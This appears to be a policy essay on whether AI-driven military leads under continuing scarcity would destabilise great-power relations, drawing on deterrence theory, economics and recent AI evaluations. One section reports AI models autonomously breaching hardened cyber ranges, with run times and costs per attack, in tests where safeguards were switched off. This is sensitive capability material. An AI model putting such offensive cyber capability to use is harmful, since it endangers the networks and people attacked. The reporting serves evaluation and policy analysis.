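# Strategic stability when advanced AI overturns the military balance but scarcity remains

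## The scenario and the ideas needed to judge it

Strategic stability is a condition in which no major power has a strong incentive to attack first or to race for new arms. American strategists developed the idea in the 1950s, when they feared that two nuclear powers might fight a war neither wanted. Advanced AI could give one state a large military lead while money, factories, chips, energy and territory stay scarce, which raises the question of whether the major powers would remain at peace.

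The scenario uses three fictional countries from a crisis game that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran in 2023 and described in *Algorithmic Stability*. Green State and Purple State are rivals, and each has nuclear weapons that could survive an attack. Orange State is a small treaty ally of Green and has a maritime dispute with Purple. In our version, Green's AI begins to design weapons and cyber tools (software for breaking into or disabling an enemy's computers) that Purple cannot match for, say, five years. Little else changes. Green still pays for steel and electricity, can build only so many of the new weapons in a year, and gives up other products when it converts a factory to make drones. Purple has the same limits and still wants the waters that Orange holds.

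Both governments now have a reason to consider war. Purple's leaders might attack early, before Green has turned its designs into forces. Green's leaders might attack somewhat later, while Purple cannot yet counter the new weapons, to settle the dispute over Orange on their own terms or to stop Purple from ever catching up. Or the likely losses might deter both. This is the intermediate scenario, in which AI decisively changes military power while economic constraints still bind. Whether either government would choose war depends on incentives that strategists have debated for about seventy years.

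### Strategic stability and its two parts

Nuclear strategists took the word "stable" from elementary physics. In his foreword to *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013), the economist Thomas Schelling recalls that a stable equilibrium recovers when something disturbs it, while an unstable one quickly falls apart. Analysts still disagree about what should recover. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) reports three usages distinguished by the American arms negotiator Edward Warner. In the broadest, stability means that states have peaceful and harmonious relations. In a narrower one, it means that nuclear-armed states do not fight each other. In the narrowest, it means that no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear force (arms race stability). Analysts still start from the narrowest version, as PIR Center's *Stability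 by Any Other Name* (2025) does.

Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first during a confrontation. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, illustrates this pressure with the example of a burglary. A householder takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, and each knows that the other may fear the same, so each has a reason to shoot in self-defence even if the other doesn't want a fight.

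Schelling turned this into a small calculation. Let peace be worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack *h*, suffering such an attack −*h*, and a simultaneous attack 0. As long as *h* is below 1, both sides prefer peace. Now add a probability *P* that the other side attacks regardless, through madness, accident or a hidden preference for war. Waiting is then worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, and striking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*. Waiting is the better choice only while

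*P* < 1 − *h*.

If *h* is 0.5, no one should shoot until their suspicion is at least 50% likely to be right. If better weapons raise *h* to 0.9, a 10% chance is enough to justify shooting.

Schelling also gives a version for unequal opponents, which suits Green and Purple better. Each side compares the odds of being attacked with a ratio, which is its loss from striking when no attack was coming divided by its loss from waiting when one was. Suppose that Purple would gain nothing from a surprise attack, so that striking by mistake would lose it the whole value of peace, set at 1. Suppose also that Green's first blow would inflict a loss of 9 on Purple, which Purple could avoid by striking in time. The ratio is 1 to 9, so Purple should strike once it puts the chance of a Green attack above 10%. The weaker side can therefore be the one quicker to strike, even with nothing to win. These figures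 are only illustrations, and the result depends on whether striking really would spare Purple the loss.

Schelling was surprised that the model produces no spiral of fear when both players are calm and know the basic probabilities. Intuitively, each player's fear should feed the other's until somebody fires. In the model, either *P* is already past the threshold for one of them, or their fears about each other's fears add nothing. The spiral returns if people shoot out of nervousness, and Schelling thought an imperfect warning system could produce it even among rational players.

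In Acton's account, arms race stability concerns the same fear over a longer period. A government that thinks its nuclear forces are vulnerable can fire them within minutes, raise their alert level within hours or days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. Acton's example of moving weapons is the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who learned in early 1962 that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. This appears to have been part of the reason he sent missiles to Cuba, which led to the Cuban missile crisis.

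Acton would reserve the term "strategic stability" for moves that states make out of fear that an adversary will use nuclear weapons first. That keeps the concept clear but leaves out half of the Green and Purple problem, because a Green government that attacks expecting to win with few losses is not reacting to any vulnerability of its own. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly allows that a stable relationship can end in a deliberate war over core interests. This is too narrow for judging whether AI would bring war. The broader definition at the top of this section therefore includes every strong incentive to attack first, whether it comes from fear, ambition or calculation, and whether or not the weapons are nuclear.

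Widening the term also answers an old objection. In 1988, critics such as Albert Wohlstetter and Stephen Prowse argued that discussions of stability attribute wars to a mere misunderstanding about who is about to attack, when states usually fight over politics. Acton agrees that politics is the main driver, but replies that once relations have gone bad, it is still better if fear doesn't push anyone to fire. Both points can be true here, since the dispute over Orange gives the states a political reason to fight, and their weapons determine how much pressure the dispute can bear before it leads to war.

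### Deterrence and the second strike

Schelling thought peace depends on neither side being able to destroy the other's ability to hit back, which is possible even between unequal powers. Equality alone is not enough, because two equally matched gunfighters in a Western each have every reason to draw first. Much of the Chinese literature, Acton reports, instead treats balance and symmetry as integral to strategic stability. On that view, a large AI lead would end stability by definition.

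The argument rests on deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by shaping what the attacker expects to follow from it. Deterrence by denial convinces an adversary that the attack will probably fail. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares it to fitting a car with cameras and anti-theft devices so that thieves look elsewhere. Deterrence by punishment threatens to make the attacker regret the attack even if it succeeds. The political scientist Glenn Snyder used both terms in the title of a 1959 paper, and his *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) asks how a state should balance deterring attacks against defending itself from them. Green can deter Purple from seizing Orange's waters by denial, if Purple expects Green's ships and drones to stop the landing, or by punishment, if Purple expects missiles to hit its own ports afterwards.

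New AI-designed weapons may not affect deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment equally. Green's drones might leave Purple unable to defend its coast, and so unable to deter by denial, without affecting the submarines Purple could use to punish an attack.

A state can deter an attack by threatening punishment only if some of its weapons would survive to strike back. Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, made this point in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He was answering a journalist who had argued that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with ten thousand missiles, since only a madman would risk losing ten cities. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would first have to survive the attack, and that each would have about a one in a million chance of doing so, even if dispersed and in strong shelters. Deterrence therefore depends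 on a second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, much more than on the number of weapons a state owns in peacetime.

Wohlstetter broke that ability down into six hurdles, and a force has to clear all of them:

1. It must operate steadily in peacetime, within a feasible budget and without accidents or false alarms.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
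3. Its commanders must be able to make the decision to retaliate and communicate it.
4. Its weapons must reach enemy territory.
5. They must penetrate the enemy's active defences, such as interceptors.
6. They must destroy their targets in spite of shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

The list dates from the age of bombers, but it shows where AI could matter. Better sensors would make the second hurdle harder to clear, cyber tools the third, and cheap interceptors the fifth. The first hurdle is partly about money, so scarcity affects nuclear deterrence from the start. A state that spends heavily on hiding its missiles has less left for getting them through defences. A later calculation addresses whether Purple's forces would clear all six hurdles.

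If they would not, Green could carry out a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy or disable all of an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. If both sides could do this, Wohlstetter wrote, they would be in an old-fashioned gun duel, where shooting first is the only reasonable hope of surviving.

This reasoning implies that each side should want the other's retaliatory weapons to be safe, which many people find perverse. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, recommended making such forces more secure and "less in need of striking quickly". In *The Strategy of Conflict* he added that the United States had to search for ways to detect submarines but should perhaps hope to find none. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviets were building invulnerable systems too. In this scenario, an AI that finds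 Purple's submarines makes Green stronger but also gives Purple a reason to fire early.

Defences can also undermine stability. Wohlstetter thought a leakproof air defence was out of reach, but he noted that a country with one could credibly threaten massive retaliation over even a minor provocation. Green, for example, could threaten nuclear war over fishing rights if it had perfect interceptors.

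But Green's leaders may not want stability above all else. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that Schelling praised secure forces on both sides but also advised President Kennedy in 1961 on how to use nuclear risk to coerce the Soviet Union over Berlin. Having allies creates a conflict between these two recommendations. If Purple no longer fears for its own missiles, it is calmer, but it may also be bolder towards Orange.

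### Preventive war and pre-emptive attack

A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to strike. According to the History News Network, international law texts usually cite Israel's action against Arab forces in the Six-Day War of 1967 as the classic justifiable case. A state starts a preventive war because it expects a rival to be stronger later, as in the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* describes the argument about Iraq's alleged weapons of mass destruction as a fear of the future, with no attack imminent.

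Officials often blur pre-emption and preventive war, presumably because pre-emption sounds like self-defence. The strategist Colin Gray distinguishes them by whether the state still has a choice about fighting. In his account, a pre-emptor has no choice left, while a preventor chooses to fight because it fears what will happen otherwise, and must guess more the further off the danger is. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, argues that the strength of the preventive motive depends on how fast a state expects to decline militarily, how far behind it will end up, how likely a later war is, and the chances of victory.

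Both governments can have this motive, at different times. Purple has it when Green has designed its forces but not yet built them, because Purple grows relatively weaker every month it waits. Green has it once its forces are ready and Purple has begun to catch up. A promise of good behaviour may not help in either case because the side growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep a bargain, which is known as the commitment problem.

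An attack is pre-emptive rather than preventive if the attacker believes the other side is about to attack. Suppose Purple learns that Green will finish a tool next month that can switch off Purple's missile launchers, and bombs Green's laboratory this week. This attack is preventive, despite the short delay, unless Purple also believes that Green is about to attack. Crisis stability mostly concerns pre-emption, so a preventive war can still happen when crisis stability is high.

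### AGI, superintelligence and decisive advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Neither threshold is precise. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that people once thought a computer that won at chess would be intelligent, but called it programming once a computer did it. The same thing happened with the board game Go. When judging the danger of war, what the systems let an army do matters more than what they are called.

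A decisive advantage is a military lead large enough to defeat or coerce every rival with acceptable losses. Green might own the only superintelligence in the world and still lack a decisive advantage, because it has built few weapons with it or because Purple could still destroy Green's cities. Conversely, a narrow system that could only find submarines might contribute a lot to one.

"Acceptable" is ambiguous in that definition, because a government could conceivably accept losses that outsiders consider unthinkable. Wohlstetter reminded readers who equated nuclear war with extinction that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered well. Technical facts about AI won't settle what cost is acceptable, so anyone who calls a lead decisive has to state the cost they are assuming.

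### The order of the judgement

Two other futures call for different reasoning. Under slow diffusion, AI spreads gradually through armies and economies, so no state gains a sudden large lead. In a post-scarcity world, AI makes goods so plentiful that states gain little by fighting over resources. The intermediate scenario lies between them, and judging how dangerous it is takes these steps:

1. Recognise the scenario, and tell it apart from slow diffusion and from abundance.
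2. Estimate how large the lead is and how long it lasts, allowing for the fielding lag, which is the time between a new weapon design and usable forces in quantity.
3. Count what money, factories, chips, energy and territory still limit.
4. Test whether the weaker side's nuclear forces could retaliate after a disarming strike.
5. Work out whether preventive war would pay, for the rival early on or for the leader later.
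6. Check the answer against past military revolutions.
7. Ask what leaders would actually believe about all this, and how a crisis could go wrong.
8. Weigh the measures that could keep the peace, including threats against a rival's AI projects, restraint by the leader, protection of retaliatory forces and agreed limits.

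## Telling the scenario apart from slow diffusion and from abundance

The same news about AI can fit three different futures. Suppose Green announces that its systems now design aircraft and drugs without human help. Purple's analysts could read this as another step in AI's slow spread through the economy, as the start of a sudden military lead, or as a sign that both countries will soon be too rich to care about Orange's waters. Four questions distinguish these futures.

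| | Slow diffusion | Intermediate scenario | Post-scarcity world |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does military capability change? | Over decades, as armies and industries adopt AI | Within a few years | Possibly very fast |
| How unequal does it become? | Gaps open gradually and rivals can respond | One state gains a lead that rivals can't match for a time | Depends on who owns the machines |
| How much does output grow? | At close to its past rate | Perhaps faster, but money, factories and energy still run short | Many times over |
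| What do states still have to fight over? | What they fight over now | The same things, plus the lead itself | Rank, territory, security and control |

These futures can occur in sequence. Green and Purple might pass through the intermediate scenario before reaching abundance, and a war during that period would be no less destructive if peaceful abundance followed.

The term "post-scarcity" is ambiguous. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out that economists call a thing scarce whenever people must choose how to allocate it, and that scarcity in this sense will always remain. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) proposes a stricter test than falling costs, requiring that the limit on resources or capacity become slack relative to demand, even after demand responds to the new conditions. Weapons may never pass that test, because two rivals who each want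 to be stronger can't both have enough. If Green can build drones at a tenth of the old price, Purple will want more drones of its own, and then Green will want more again.

### Why abundance might calm rivalry

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) that the prospect of enormous growth weakens the motive to fight over resources, because a fair share of the larger total is worth more than anything a state could seize today. He compares growth of 50% with growth by a factor of 1,000 and values resources on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling is worth the same.

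Green and Purple each start with half the world's resources. If the total grows by 50% and they keep equal shares, each gains 0.58 of a doubling. If Green takes 90% instead, it gains 1.43 doublings, more than twice as much. If the total grows a thousandfold, an equal share gives Green 9.97 doublings and a 90% share gives it 10.81, so almost all the benefit comes from growth.

But winning the 90% share adds 0.85 of a doubling in both cases. Abundance makes that gain smaller relative to the gain from growth, but not smaller in absolute terms, so whether Green should fight depends on what it would lose in a defeat. If defeat would wipe out the growth and leave Green where it started, fighting for the 90% share pays off once Green's chance of winning exceeds 41% with 50% growth, or 92% with thousandfold growth. If the growth would survive the war and the loser would keep 10%, Green needs a 73%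 chance of winning in both cases, so abundance doesn't affect the decision.

Shared abundance therefore deters wars that would destroy it. A nuclear exchange would surely destroy it, but a disarming strike that left Purple unable to retaliate might not. Drexler partly concedes the point about the formula in a footnote, and argues that, viewed from the present, most people would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about receiving $200 million instead of $100 million. That is psychologically plausible, but it assumes leaders see the whole transformation coming and treat it as a single decision. Drexler says outright that the argument works only if they understand the prospects in advance.

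In a companion essay, *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he adds that no competitor can be sure how fast AI will advance, what weapons a rival will invent or how a war between AI-equipped forces would go. That uncertainty makes seeking dominance a poor gamble. But if the uncertainty lifted, he notes, an adversary might see a rival confident of victory as a threat to its existence, and strike.

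*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by considering a bargain. Before anyone knows who will build superintelligence, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it, so they could agree that the winner will share. But the winner would have no incentive to keep the agreement, which is the commitment problem again. The promise of abundance could help keep the peace in the intermediate scenario, before abundance arrives, but only if Purple has some reason to believe that Green will still share when it no longer needs to.

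### What stays scarce however much states produce

Jens Jørund Tyssedal takes the opposite position in *The Mirage of Abundance* (*Journal of Social Philosophy*), arguing that AI cannot end scarcity. Rank, for example, stays scarce however much states produce, because only one state can be first. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as AI meets people's material needs, they will put more effort into seeking status, and goods valued for their origin or rarity will become relatively more expensive. The paper is about consumers, but by analogy, governments that care about prestige could well behave the same way.

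Territory can't be copied either. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* distinguishes inputs that an economy can reproduce from those it can't, which become the bottlenecks as everything else grows. Abundance would make the fish in Orange's waters nearly worthless to Purple, but a strait through which Purple's submarines reach the open ocean would keep its value.

Drexler acknowledges that security and control are harder problems for his argument. He writes that the desire for power over others "remains problematic", and he asserts that defences can make unequal states safe from each other, but leaves the full argument for elsewhere. If he is wrong about defences, growth could make things worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a much larger industrial base could produce much larger nuclear arsenals. They also use a toy model to show how accelerating growth can widen a small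 lead, even if neither country does anything better than the other. Suppose an economy's size at time *t* is *e* raised to the power *t*², and two countries follow this curve with one a single time unit ahead. The leader's economy is about 20 times larger when the follower is at *t* = 1, and about 150 times larger when the follower is at *t* = 2.

Growth could also reduce the risk of war by making people richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that rising incomes have this effect, partly because richer people will pay more to avoid disaster. That evidence comes from economies that grew over decades, so we can infer little from it about a leap that makes one state 20 times richer than its rival.

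The critics are right about the definition, since something always stays scarce. Whether abundance makes war less likely depends on what the dispute is about. Abundance should weaken disputes over fish, oil and markets, but it would do much less to reassure a Purple government that mainly fears being at Green's mercy.

### Why slow diffusion is calmer

Slow diffusion leaves old disputes in place and makes nobody suddenly rich, but it is calmer than a sudden military shift because rivals have time to adapt. If Green's drones improve by a few per cent a year, Purple can copy them, buy interceptors, form alliances or accept a slightly weaker position. On superintelligence, IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says that the United States may never gain a decisive advantage if AI improves too slowly, and that China may not notice in time to respond if it improves too fast. On policy,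 *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) observes that a state can pursue general technological advantage without racing to build superintelligence.

Slow diffusion can still leave countries unequal. Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), suggested that if private companies drive AI, military uses may spread quickly and limit the advantage of moving first. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, dispute this using the history of electricity. They call electricity a general-purpose technology, which keeps improving, spreads into nearly every sector and needs many other changes before it brings much benefit. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904 but lacked the electrical industry to exploit electricity across its forces. Britain had such an industry and pulled ahead. Gaps can last even between rich countries.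 By their calculation, the American rate of computerisation was nearly double Japan's from 2000 to 2005, decades after the personal computer appeared.

The same holds for whole economies. In ChinaTalk's interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding attributes Britain's industrial lead more to the gradual spread of machinery through the economy than to the spectacular growth of cotton textiles. Slow diffusion can leave one state far ahead, but there is no moment at which Purple's leaders learn that they have two years to act.

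### Whether military change comes before prosperity

The intermediate scenario requires AI to transform military power before it transforms the economy. This could happen because an army can buy a few costly systems, while an economy has to rebuild hospitals, farms, building sites and courts one sector at a time. Suppose Green spends 0.5% of its output on drones, and AI lets it build twice as many for the same money. Its drone force doubles, but national output rises by only about 0.5%, even if statisticians count the extra drones in full. That increase is hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year.

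The systems need not be costly. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that advantage increasingly goes to the side that can destroy expensive targets cheaply, and that a small specialised model that makes a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) more accurate can matter more than a far larger general one. If a drone costs 1 unit and hits one time in ten, each hit costs 10 units on average. If it hits one time in two, each hit costs 2. This argument weakens the claim about "a few costly systems" but strengthens the case that military change would come first, because cheap weapons need even less from the rest of the economy.

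Some of the more dramatic illustrations need checking. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. Their footnote gives each drone a space of 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres but miscalculates the volume as 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32. At the correct volume, their 10 billion drones would need a second hangar. The conclusion still holds, since two hangars are trivial beside a national economy, but the calculation leaves out the chips, batteries and explosives that the drones would need.

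Ding and Dafoe offer the best reason to expect the reverse order. A general-purpose technology matures mostly through civilian use, because it has far more civilian uses than military ones, and its largest military effects come only after a long delay. The economist Robert Solow observed in the 1980s that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. If AI follows the same course, Green's banks and factories will change first and later help to change its navy.

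But they also find that Russia kept pace with Britain in adopting submarines, a narrow technology, even while it fell behind in electrification. Nuclear fission was also narrow, with few military applications but enormous effects. AI is plausibly a general-purpose technology, but it might be used to invent narrow ones, such as a sensor that finds submarines or a tool that blinds an early-warning network. A state could use those without first adopting AI throughout its army. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) partly supports this, arguing that AI could make breakthrough research much cheaper, so that advantage may depend less on rare experts and more on computing power.

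The two views also conflict less than they seem to, because commercial use could come first, decisive military use second and general prosperity last. Companies may sell AI for years before any army relies on it, and the intermediate scenario still arises if the army gains its advantage before the economy has reorganized. Early commercial use would rule the scenario out only if prosperity also came before the military lead, and the history of electricity and computers suggests that prosperity comes slowly.

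### Where published scenarios fit

In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026) describe eight possible worlds. The worlds differ in whether AI reaches superintelligence or stays "bounded and jagged" (impressive in some tasks, poor in others, and eventually limited), whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier.

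Sullivan and Feldman's first two worlds are closest to the intermediate scenario, because superintelligence is possible and catching up is hard. If China is racing, they expect something between an arms race and a space race, in which the United States might briefly be alone in the lead and have to decide whether to stop others from catching up. If China is not racing, the United States dominates for a time, but they think China would probably start racing "overnight" once it saw American success. Where copying is easy, a lead might not last long enough to use. In their fifth world, superintelligence is not possible, catching up is hard, and China is racing, so the contest is long and slow. That resembles slow diffusion, although a bounded AI could still be extremely good at the one task that mattered to an army.

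In the extreme case of hard catch-up, the best AI also makes the fastest improvements to AI, so the leader's margin can only widen. The race can then end in three ways: the leader gains a decisive advantage over everyone, humans lose control of the AI, or a state that is falling behind starts a major war to stop the leader. This argument assumes that access to AI determines everything else. That assumption fails in the intermediate scenario because Green must still build what its AI designs, which gives Purple both time and a reason to respond.

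Other sets of scenarios divide the future by who controls AI. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) combines fast or gradual progress with centralised or dispersed development to produce five scenarios, from a plateau to a takeoff in which AI automates its own improvement. RAND builds eight scenarios around the centralisation of AGI. In "Cold War 2", dispersed development strengthens America's rivals, and in "The New '90s", centralised development empowers the United States while others trail. None of these three sets makes output growth or remaining scarcity a main axis, so a reader who uses one still has to work out separately what the states in it would be fighting over.

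### Indicators and how they mislead

Economic growth is the best test of whether scarcity has ended, but it is a poor test of whether a state has gained a military lead. Drexler puts normal world growth at around 3.5% a year, a rate at which output doubles in about 20 years and grows a thousandfold in about 200. Growing a thousandfold in 20 years would take 41% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that technology raised average incomes by about 1% a year over the past century, so fitting a century of that progress into a decade would mean roughly 10% a year. Several years of 10% growth would be strong evidence against slow diffusion, but a thousandfold expansion would take more than 70 years at that rate, and states would still have scarce resources to fight over.

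By October 2026 such an acceleration was still a forecast. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat it as possible and report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. The absence of an acceleration so far counts against abundance being close, but it does not favour slow diffusion over the intermediate scenario, because a large military change can happen while growth figures look ordinary, as with Green's drones. Growth figures can also overstate AI's effect, since building data centres raises output before the AI inside them has done anything useful.

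Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better guide to whether AI is spreading through whole sectors. Broad, steady gains would favour slow diffusion, and explosive gains would favour abundance. Flat productivity proves little, since Robert Solow observed in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Relative prices are also useful evidence. If services that AI can perform become cheap while land and energy become more expensive, the economy is being limited by things it can't reproduce, and the intermediate scenario remains possible.

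AI companies' revenue is easy to track but often misread. Fast growth shows that customers find the technology useful, which fits the view that commerce comes first. But *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* notes that firms with market power can keep prices above cost even as the cost approaches zero, so high revenue may indicate continuing scarcity. Falling revenue can also mislead. In Sullivan and Feldman's third world, rivals copy superintelligence so quickly that many of the companies that build it fail, and an analyst who looked only at their accounts might conclude that AI had fallen short of expectations.

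Military adoption is the most direct evidence, but it is also the hardest to measure. Contracts and budgets record only purchases, and Ding and Dafoe warn that buying one dynamo is not electrification. An army could own thousands of AI systems and fight much as before, or gain a great deal from a software update that appears in no budget. Changes in the cost of destroying a given target would be better evidence, as would exercises in which AI-equipped units repeatedly beat larger ones. Such results would favour the intermediate scenario if one state achieved them and its rivals did not, and slow diffusion if several armies improved together.

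Writing in 2026, Rendall and colleagues think that AI coding agents have become so important to AI engineering that the early stages of self-reinforcing progress are arguably visible. This favours fast change over the plateau that the Centre for Future Generations imagined for late 2026, in which defence analysts no longer expected AI to give anyone a decisive edge. But faster software research is still some distance from a working weapon. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but its stance could change very quickly if Sullivan and Feldman are right about how it would react to an American breakthrough.

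## Estimating the size and length of a military lead

Green's five-year lead has so far been an assumption. To replace it with an estimate, an analyst needs to know what AI would let Green's forces do that Purple's could not, and how long Purple would take to copy or counter those capabilities.

AI has to work through something else to win a battle, so Lonergan (2025) likens it to electricity in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. The paper groups AI's military uses into intelligence analysis, support for commanders' decisions, weapons such as drones, and cyber operations. Faster weapons research is a fifth route, and probably the slowest to have an effect.

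In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND study from January 2026, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues split warfare into four "building block" competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. For each, they ask what changes when human brainpower stops being a bottleneck. They advise the US military to use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience, one for each competition. This method avoids guessing which weapons armies will own in 2035, and a reader can reject one conclusion and keep the other three. But it also separates things that a real war would combine, since a drone swarm is of little use to an army that can't find its targets.

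### Autonomous weapons in large numbers

The RAND researchers favour quantity over quality. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won* describes their example, in which a swarm of 950 cheap drones beats a force of individually better ones. The result comes from a First World War mathematical model, presumably the British engineer Frederick Lanchester's square law. In that model every unit can fire at every enemy unit, so the larger side deals more damage and spreads the damage it takes over more targets. A force's strength is the effectiveness of one unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. If Green has 100 aircraft, each nine times as effective as a Purple drone, Purple can match them with only 300 drones, because 9 × 100² and 300² both equal 90,000.

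Doubling the number of drones quadruples their strength, so the earlier example in which AI let Green build twice as many for the same money now looks more serious. But the law also helps the defender. If Purple can stop half of the drones before they fire, Green's strength falls back to its original level. The law doesn't hold where only a few units can fight at a time, as in a narrow strait. Strength there grows only in proportion to numbers, and Purple would need 900 drones to match the same 100 aircraft.

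The war in Ukraine shows how quickly such counters appear. Weisiger (2025) observes in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that both sides invested in targeted jamming and plain netting as drones became more important. Some units then turned to drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect. Weisiger concludes that anything that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an army has to keep replacing it. A lead in drones therefore depends partly on how fast a state can resupply them.

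### Sensing and targeting

Modern armies survive by dispersing and hiding, because forces massed in the open come under heavy fire. If Green had an AI that could find every vehicle by combining satellite images, radio signals and drone video, Purple would lose that protection, and Green could destroy Purple's air defences before sending in aircraft.

Purple can counter with deception. Suppose it puts out nine convincing decoys for every real air-defence launcher. Green must then fire ten missiles to be sure of destroying one launcher. If AI lets Green recognise eight of the nine decoys, two missiles are enough. But Purple can also use AI to make its decoys move and transmit like real launchers, and Green then needs more missiles again.

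Edward Geist expects the hiders to do well in this contest. Lonergan reports his argument that AI may become a "fog of war machine", better at deceiving an enemy than at seeing through deception. The RAND study also emphasizes deception, but Geist co-wrote it, so it isn't independent support. Neither side has much evidence from war between equally advanced AI systems, and the answer may differ between a desert and a forest. The answer matters most for missile submarines and mobile launchers, which a later section examines.

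### Faster command

AI can read more reports than any staff and recommend a response in seconds. How much that helps depends on what else takes time. Suppose a drone needs three hours to reach its target. If AI cuts the time to choose that target from an hour to a minute, the attack takes about three hours instead of four. A crew with 30 seconds to stop an incoming missile would gain far more from the same software.

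Speed also gives an army a reason to centralise, since one system could in principle direct every unit at once. This would work only while the army could communicate, so Purple would try to jam or cut its links. The RAND paper favours mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. Units that fight this way can carry on without a link to headquarters. Lonergan also cites Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who expect AI to help armies mostly with organisation, planning and logistics, and doubt that it can replace human judgement in the confusion of battle.

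### Cyber operations

In a war, a cyber attack could blind radars, disrupt supply systems or shut down a port while conventional forces moved. Cyber attack is the best-measured route to a military lead, largely because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks and has AI models attack them.

One of these, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, weak defences and a planted route of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest has stronger security and no planted route, and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12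 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and AISI's chief executive had expected it to hold out for much longer.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several test conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no security staff monitored the network and no human or AI responded to the intrusion. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, AISI thinks a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results.

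The absence of defenders is probably the most important of these conditions. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that a US government team of human testers attacked two organisations and got into both. Staff at a water facility quickly isolated the intruders, while a government body received alerts and failed to act on them. Good defenders can evidently stop an attacker who is already inside, though two cases are too few to show how often they do, and an AI might move faster than the testers did.

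Other tests also show limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" class. A military command network presumably resembles the Elite challenges more than the easy ones.

Defenders have also had time to prepare. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, and attacks had not yet risen to match (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). But Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, according to the same article. By November, the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Later that month,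 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but these exploited no new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

For Green, a cyber lead is therefore large but perishable. Each flaw it finds in Purple's systems is useful only until Purple repairs it, and an attack reveals the flaw. The RAND paper's advice to seek resilience is consistent with this, because a force that can keep working after a break-in, or recover within hours, gives the attacker little time to exploit the disruption. Scarcity hardly limits cyberattacks, however. At $168 each, a thousand attacks like the one on Zero Energy would cost $168,000, less than many single missiles.

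### Faster weapons research

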